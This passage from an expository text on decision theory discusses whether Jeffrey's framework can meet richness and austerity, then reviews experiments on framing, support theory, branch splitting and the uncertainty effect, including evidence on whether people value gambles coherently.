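Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein give a different argument for Jeffrey's framework in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025). They start from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world and should be able to think of herself that way. Her model should contain every proposition she can meaningfully consider, including those about her own acts and beliefs ("richness"), and leave out whatever she thinks is impossible ("austerity").

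Jeffrey's framework can meet both conditions, but Savage's theory meets neither, because its agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts and has to rank impossible gambles.

Austerity needs care when probabilities are spread over infinitely many cases. A commenter observed that each exact value of a physical constant may have probability zero, like each exact landing point of the dart, although one of them is correct. Every complete world in an atomless algebra also has probability zero, including the actual world, so "probability zero" can't simply mean "impossible". Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein see an advantage in leaving such cases out of the algebra. They trace the idea to Kolmogorov's 1948 paper *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (Kolmogorov 1995), which Jeffrey translated.

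Another commenter asked how austerity affects counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* answers that many of them are really lessons for the future. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100. When she says "I should have entered room B", she may mean that rooms like B are a good bet next time.

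This reading doesn't help someone who will never face a similar choice. The commenter's example was a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if he expects her to take that box alone after seeing the money. An agent who would take both finds that box empty and leaves with $1,000. She might reasonably say that she would be rich if she were a different sort of person, but an austere model can't include the possibility that the box is full, because she can see that it is empty. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein accept that some causal theories built on Jeffrey's algebra may also violate a strict form of austerity, because those theories rely on what would happen if the agent did something she is certain not to do.

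Words like "today" pose a problem for richness. In a commenter's example, a woman wakes on each of seven days with no memory of the others and picks one of two envelopes. After the first day, the money is always in the envelope she didn't pick the day before. If her opinion about where the money is today leads her to pick the same envelope every time, she will be wrong on at least six days. The commenter concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" isn't a proper proposition in this case. The reply was that once "today" has a precise meaning, richness only requires the model to include whatever beliefs she has, accurate or not. Demski's reviewer had asked for a general account of which sentences express propositions, and this reply doesn't provide one.

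Savage's theory can also be made rich, because his states don't have to be states of the outside world and could include facts about the agent's own acts. But if "I move" is one of the woman's states, the act of staying must have an outcome in a state where she moves. Enriching the model this way gives her more impossible combinations to rank, so austerity is harder for Savage's theory to meet than richness.

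## Do people value events consistently when the description changes?

If only the river, the sea or heavy rain can flood a woman's home, then "my home floods" and "the river, the sea or heavy rain floods my home" are the same proposition. A coherent agent gives them the same probability and value. In experiments people often don't, but it can be hard to tell whether the inconsistency comes from their probabilities, their values or how they understood the question.

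### Listing the ways an event could happen

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more probable when someone "unpacks" it by listing the ways it could happen. Listing the ways it could fail to happen makes it seem less probable.

In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A description's support is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of one description against another is its share of their combined support. A list of an event's particular cases can bring to mind evidence that a general description of the event doesn't, so the list has at least as much support.

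Suppose the woman assigns a support of 1 to "my home floods" and 4 to "my home does not flood". She then puts the risk of a flood at 1/5, or 20%. If someone mentions the river, the sea and heavy rain, her support for a flood might rise to 1.5, which would raise her estimate of the risk to 1.5 / 5.5, or about 27%. With her earlier values of −20 for moving with a flood and 10 for moving without one, the value of moving would fall from 4 to about 1.8.

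Tversky and Koehler also found that people's probabilities for an event and its denial add up to 1. The excess appears when people divide the event into parts and judge each part separately. So the woman's probabilities could add up to 1 for an event and its denial, but exceed 1 when she judges the event's parts separately. The excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, such as how many homes in a hundred will flood.

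The failure here is in the woman's probabilities, but it isn't obvious which answer is wrong. If the list reminded her of a sea flood she had forgotten, 27% may be the better estimate. In that case she changed her mind for a reason, and her two answers are based on different information. She is incoherent only if she would give both answers with the same things in mind.

### Insurance against one cause or any cause

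Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found similar conflicts in what people would pay for insurance (*Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, 1993). People offered more for cover against a plane crash caused by terrorism than for cover against a crash from any cause.

The broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does, and in other cases too. Even the belief that death in a terrorist attack is especially terrible can't justify the higher price, because the broader policy also covers such a death. More likely, the word "terrorism" brings frightening scenes to mind and makes a crash seem more probable. Some people may also have misunderstood the offer, for example by suspecting that a policy for "any cause" had exclusions in the small print.

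The choices were hypothetical, but Johnson, Hershey and colleagues give examples from insurance markets that suggest the same effects occur in real purchases. They also found that how premiums and benefits were framed affected people's judgments, so the problem was not limited to probabilities.

### Splitting one branch of a gamble

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum told people the chance of each prize in his gambles, which left less room for them to differ about how likely each prize was. In one experiment, he asked students to choose between two gambles. The first gave a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. The second gave an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. Most students chose the second.

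Now split the 90% branch of the first gamble and the 10% branch of the second:

| Chance | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

The first gamble is at least as good in every row and better in two. When Birnbaum presented the gambles in this form, most people chose the first one.

Splitting a branch makes no difference under the value formula, since an 85% chance and a 5% chance of the same prize together contribute exactly what a 90% chance would. Birnbaum's explanation is that people give each branch some weight just for being a branch, so splitting a good branch makes a gamble more attractive and splitting a bad one makes it less attractive. Changing the utility function for money can't remove this effect, because it comes from the weights. People who make the Allais choices can say that winning nothing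 feels worse after turning down a certain million, but it is much harder to justify valuing a gamble differently because its 90% chance of $96 is printed on two lines instead of one.

### A gamble priced below its worst prize

In *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006), Gneezy, List and Wu reported that people priced a gamble below its worst prize, an apparent violation of the averaging axiom. Their experiments had more than 1,000 participants. Mislavsky and Simonsohn describe one of the results in *When Risk is Weird* (2016). People would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 bookstore gift card, but only $16.12 for a gamble that would give them either a $50 or a $100 card, with equal chances.

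Gneezy and his colleagues also found the effect with delayed payments, sports cards and work, and with both real and hypothetical stakes. When people priced gift cards hypothetically, the effect appeared if the chances were even or 60 to 40, but not if they were more unequal. They proposed that people estimate a gamble's average prize and then subtract something for the risk, without first considering what each prize is worth to them.

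Strictly, the averaging axiom relates the value of the gamble to the values of its two parts, "I gamble and get the $50 card" and "I gamble and get the $100 card", not to the value of a card bought in the ordinary way. Someone who dislikes lotteries might value a card less if she won it in a lottery than if she bought it, and her low price for the gamble would then be coherent. To find a violation, we have to compare the gamble with a sure prize that she gets in the same way.

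### Did people understand the gamble?

Some participants may have thought they could win nothing. Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen tested this by asking people about the gamble afterwards. *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results. Only 29% to 43% of people passed the test with the original wording or another purely verbal description, compared with 69% to 87% when the description used a coin flip or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among groups who had failed. But Mislavsky and Simonsohn report that the effect appeared in a substantial share of participants when the same data were reanalysed by comparing the whole range of prices instead of the averages.

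Rydval and colleagues tried to remove the confusion by showing students in Prague the gamble itself. An experimenter put two gift certificates, one worth twice as much as the other, in a bag and demonstrated how to draw one. Some students priced the draw and others priced the worse certificate. The table gives their average prices as percentages of the worse certificate's face value.

| Task | Price of the draw | Price of the worse prize |
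|---|---|---|
| Gift certificates, hypothetical | 88% | 69% |
| Gift certificates, real money | 84% | 63% |
| Payment in a year's time, hypothetical | 79% | 48% |

Participants valued the draw more in every task, as averaging requires. The real-money comparison had 53 students in each group, while the hypothetical comparison for gift certificates had only 26 and 15.

These results don't establish that confusion caused the original effect. Rydval and colleagues also tried the original wording on 32 students, who on average priced the lottery at 90% of the worse certificate's face value. They didn't ask a matching group to price the certificate alone, so they can't tell whether the effect would have appeared in Prague with that wording. Their certificates also stayed valid for longer than those in the original study.

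Other experiments found the effect among people who understood. In an experiment by Simonsohn, 79% of participants passed Keren and Willemsen's comprehension test and 92% passed a multiple-choice version. A related experiment with similar wording still showed a strong effect.

### The word "lottery" and the locked box

The name of a gamble can also change how much people value it. Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein, in *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept* (2013), asked 119 people to price a gamble that would give them a $10 or a $20 gift card. Among those who knew that $10 was the worst result, the average price was $9.52 when the researchers called the gamble a gift card and $5.68 when they called it a lottery ticket.

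A second experiment, with 418 people, compared buyers with sellers. For an even chance of a $50 or a $100 card, buyers offered $42.64 when it was called a "gift certificate" and $25.60 when it was called a "lottery ticket". Sellers asked for $49.68 and $50.74, respectively. If the word "lottery" made the prospect itself seem worse, sellers should have asked less for the ticket. Yang and colleagues conclude that buyers are afraid of making a bad deal. So the description may change what people offer without changing how much they value what they would get.

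But the label can't be the whole explanation. *Why are lotteries valued less?* (Newman and Mochon, 2012) reports the effect in a company promotion that never used the word "lottery". It also reports the effect when the two prizes had similar or identical values.

Mislavsky and Simonsohn noticed that when earlier experiments made a prize uncertain, they also made the purchase odd, by asking people to buy a coin flip or an unmarked envelope. Mislavsky and Simonsohn therefore kept the purchase odd but removed the risk. In one version people paid for a token to exchange for a gift card, and in another they paid to open a locked box with a card inside. The table shows average hypothetical prices from an experiment with 604 people, each of whom priced one offer.

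| Way of buying | $50 card for sure | $50 or $100 card, equal chances | $100 card for sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | $43.50 | not tested | $86.49 |
| With a token | $31.64 | $37.23 | $65.93 |
| From a locked box | $29.44 | $25.23 | $51.47 |

People value both gambles less than a $50 card bought outright, which is the original effect. But averaging applies to prices within the same row. With tokens, the gamble's price falls between the prices of its two prizes. With boxes, it is about $4 below the lower of the two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

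Mislavsky and Simonsohn then ran the box version in a laboratory with 219 people. They picked one in twenty participants at random, gave each of them $100, and made the sale only if the person's stated price was above a hidden price set in advance. The average price was $38.70 for a $50 card bought outright, about $30.50 for the same card in a box, and $39.24 for a box with a card worth either $50 or $100. When both options came in a box, people offered more on average for the gamble than for its worst prize.

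The experiments have no condition in which a purchase is risky but not odd. If people would pay just as little for a risk in an ordinary setting, the oddness wouldn't explain the effect. Mislavsky and Simonsohn think this unlikely, but they say their data can't rule it out. Such a condition is hard to design because where people expect risk, as with shares, a riskless offer looks strange.

### Later tests

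Gao and Jung (2019) proposed that people feel free to hunt for a bargain when a purchase looks like a game, whereas fairness keeps them from offering very little for an ordinary gift card. They tested this with 400 people who imagined having $100 and said how much they would give to charity. On average, people offered $28.49 to a charity they had ranked third of four, and $36.78 when a coin would decide between that charity and their favourite. When other participants priced gift cards that would go to charity, they again offered less for the gamble than for its worse outcome, so the charitable setting hadn't removed the effect. If Gao and Jung are right, the low prices are a form of bargaining and a poor measure of value in Jeffrey's sense.

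Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, used choices instead of prices. In a survey of 674 people, 36.5% preferred $25 in cash to a $50 gift card, but 61.5% preferred the cash to a lottery for a $50 or a $100 card. When the lottery came with a reminder that the prize would be at least a $50 card, the share who preferred the cash fell to 44.7%.

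In a second survey, of 814 people, 24% took the cash over the sure card and 40% took it over the lottery. Only 21% took the cash when the question said that, of every 100 players, 50 win a $50 card and the other 50 win a $100 card. The gamble is the same, so the earlier refusals of the lottery look more like misunderstanding than dislike of risk.

The same people also chose a real bonus, with amounts a hundred times smaller. 64% took 25 cents over a 50-cent card, but only 48% took it over a coin toss for a 50-cent or a one-dollar card, so more people chose the coin toss than the 50-cent card. The experiment can't separate the effect of real payment from the effect of small stakes. The bonus question also mentioned a coin toss, which the main question did not.

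Overall, the uncertainty effect is weak evidence against averaging. It is easy to reproduce with some questions, but it shrinks or disappears when people see the procedure clearly or get the sure prize in the same way as an uncertain one.

### Can two groups show that one person is incoherent?

In most of these experiments, one group priced the gamble and another priced the sure prize, so no one stated two conflicting prices. But if researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can still work out a minimum share of people who would give conflicting prices if asked for both.

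Suppose 70% of one group price a gamble below $30, while only 30% of another price the sure prize below $30. If the groups are alike, at least 40% of people would price the gamble below $30 and the prize at $30 or more. Simonsohn used this kind of reasoning, and Mislavsky and Simonsohn applied it to their own data. When the sure prize also came by token or box, the minimum share was 3.3% for tokens and 19.7% for boxes, and neither was clearly above zero.

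The calculation shows how people would answer each question if they saw it alone. They might interpret the two questions differently, or correct their answers if they saw both. Birnbaum showed that comparing answers from separate groups can mislead. He asked one group how large the number 9 is and another how large 221 is, and the average rating was higher for 9. People presumably compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other large ones. Prices in dollars are less prone to this problem than ratings, but a person's idea of a good price may still depend on what she compares the offer with.

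Evidence of incoherence is stronger when the same person gives both answers and can still see the first. Rydval and colleagues describe such an experiment by Doron Sonsino. People priced three gift certificates and then priced lotteries between pairs of them, with their earlier prices in view. In almost 12% of cases they priced the lottery below both of its prizes, and 27% of people did this at least once. Some of them may have misread a long description or bid carelessly in the online auction, but when Sonsino asked for an explanation, the most common choice was "aversion to lotteries". For someone who really has that aversion, a certificate won in a lottery and one bought outright are different prospects, so her prices may be coherent.

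### Does it help to estimate the parts first?

If people's judgments change with the description, they might do better to judge the parts and calculate the whole. Research on estimating quantities suggests that whether this helps depends on how much they already know. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which people estimated a number either directly or by multiplying estimates of its parts. Using the parts made people more accurate when the number was extreme and very uncertain, but often made them less accurate with other numbers.

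Those problems involved multiplication, whereas an event's value is an average, so the results don't apply directly. But the value formula shows when working from parts should help. Suppose the woman's values for moving with and without a flood each have a typical error of 2, and the errors are unrelated. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the typical error in their average is 2 × √(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 1.65. With four equally likely parts, it would be 1. If all her errors come from the same source, such as a good mood, averaging doesn't reduce them.

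She also has to estimate the weights. The two parts differ in value by 30, so an error of 0.05 in the risk of a flood changes the value of moving by 1.5. Unpacking a flood into its causes can bias her estimate in the same direction every time. If she judges floods from the river, the sea and heavy rain separately, at 10%, 9% and 8%, and still puts the chance of no flood at 80%, her probabilities add up to 107%. If she scales them down to total 100%, the risk of a flood becomes about 25%, and the value of moving falls from 4 to 2.4. Her numbers are then coherent, but they are more accurate only if the true risk is closer to 25% than to 20%. Someone who has lived on the coast for years may do better to judge the move as a whole.

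### What mistakes can tell us about a theory of coherence

Jeffrey's theory concerns how probabilities and values ought to fit together, so participants' mistakes in experiments don't refute it, but they do count against using it to describe people. Bolker's theorem starts from a ranking of propositions. If a person's ranking changes with the wording of a proposition, she has no single ranking for the theorem to represent, and an observer would infer different beliefs from different wordings.

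A defender of the theory can't call every violation a mistake, though. People who fully understand a choice and still violate the averaging axiom after hearing the argument for it might care about something the experimenter's description left out, or they might have a reason to reject the axiom. We therefore need a way to tell mistakes from considered preferences.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying mistakes in risky choices in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* The first tests for specific misconceptions, the second uses people's stated confidence in their choices, and the third checks whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The three methods identified different choices as mistaken and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk are genuine.

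Oprea (2024) used the third method, turning standard lotteries into riskless payments that people had to work out from the same lists of amounts. People misvalued these payments in much the same way as they valued the lotteries, which suggests that some apparent attitudes to risk come from the difficulty of combining amounts and chances. However, participants may have mistaken the riskless payments for lotteries, which would make the similarity weaker evidence for this.

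The prices people state can also misrepresent their values even when they understand the question. Shubatt and Yang (2026) argue in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* that people make systematic errors when they price gambles because it is hard to compare a gamble with a sum of money. On their account, some patterns that look like strange preferences are measurement errors. A person with coherent values could therefore state incoherent prices.
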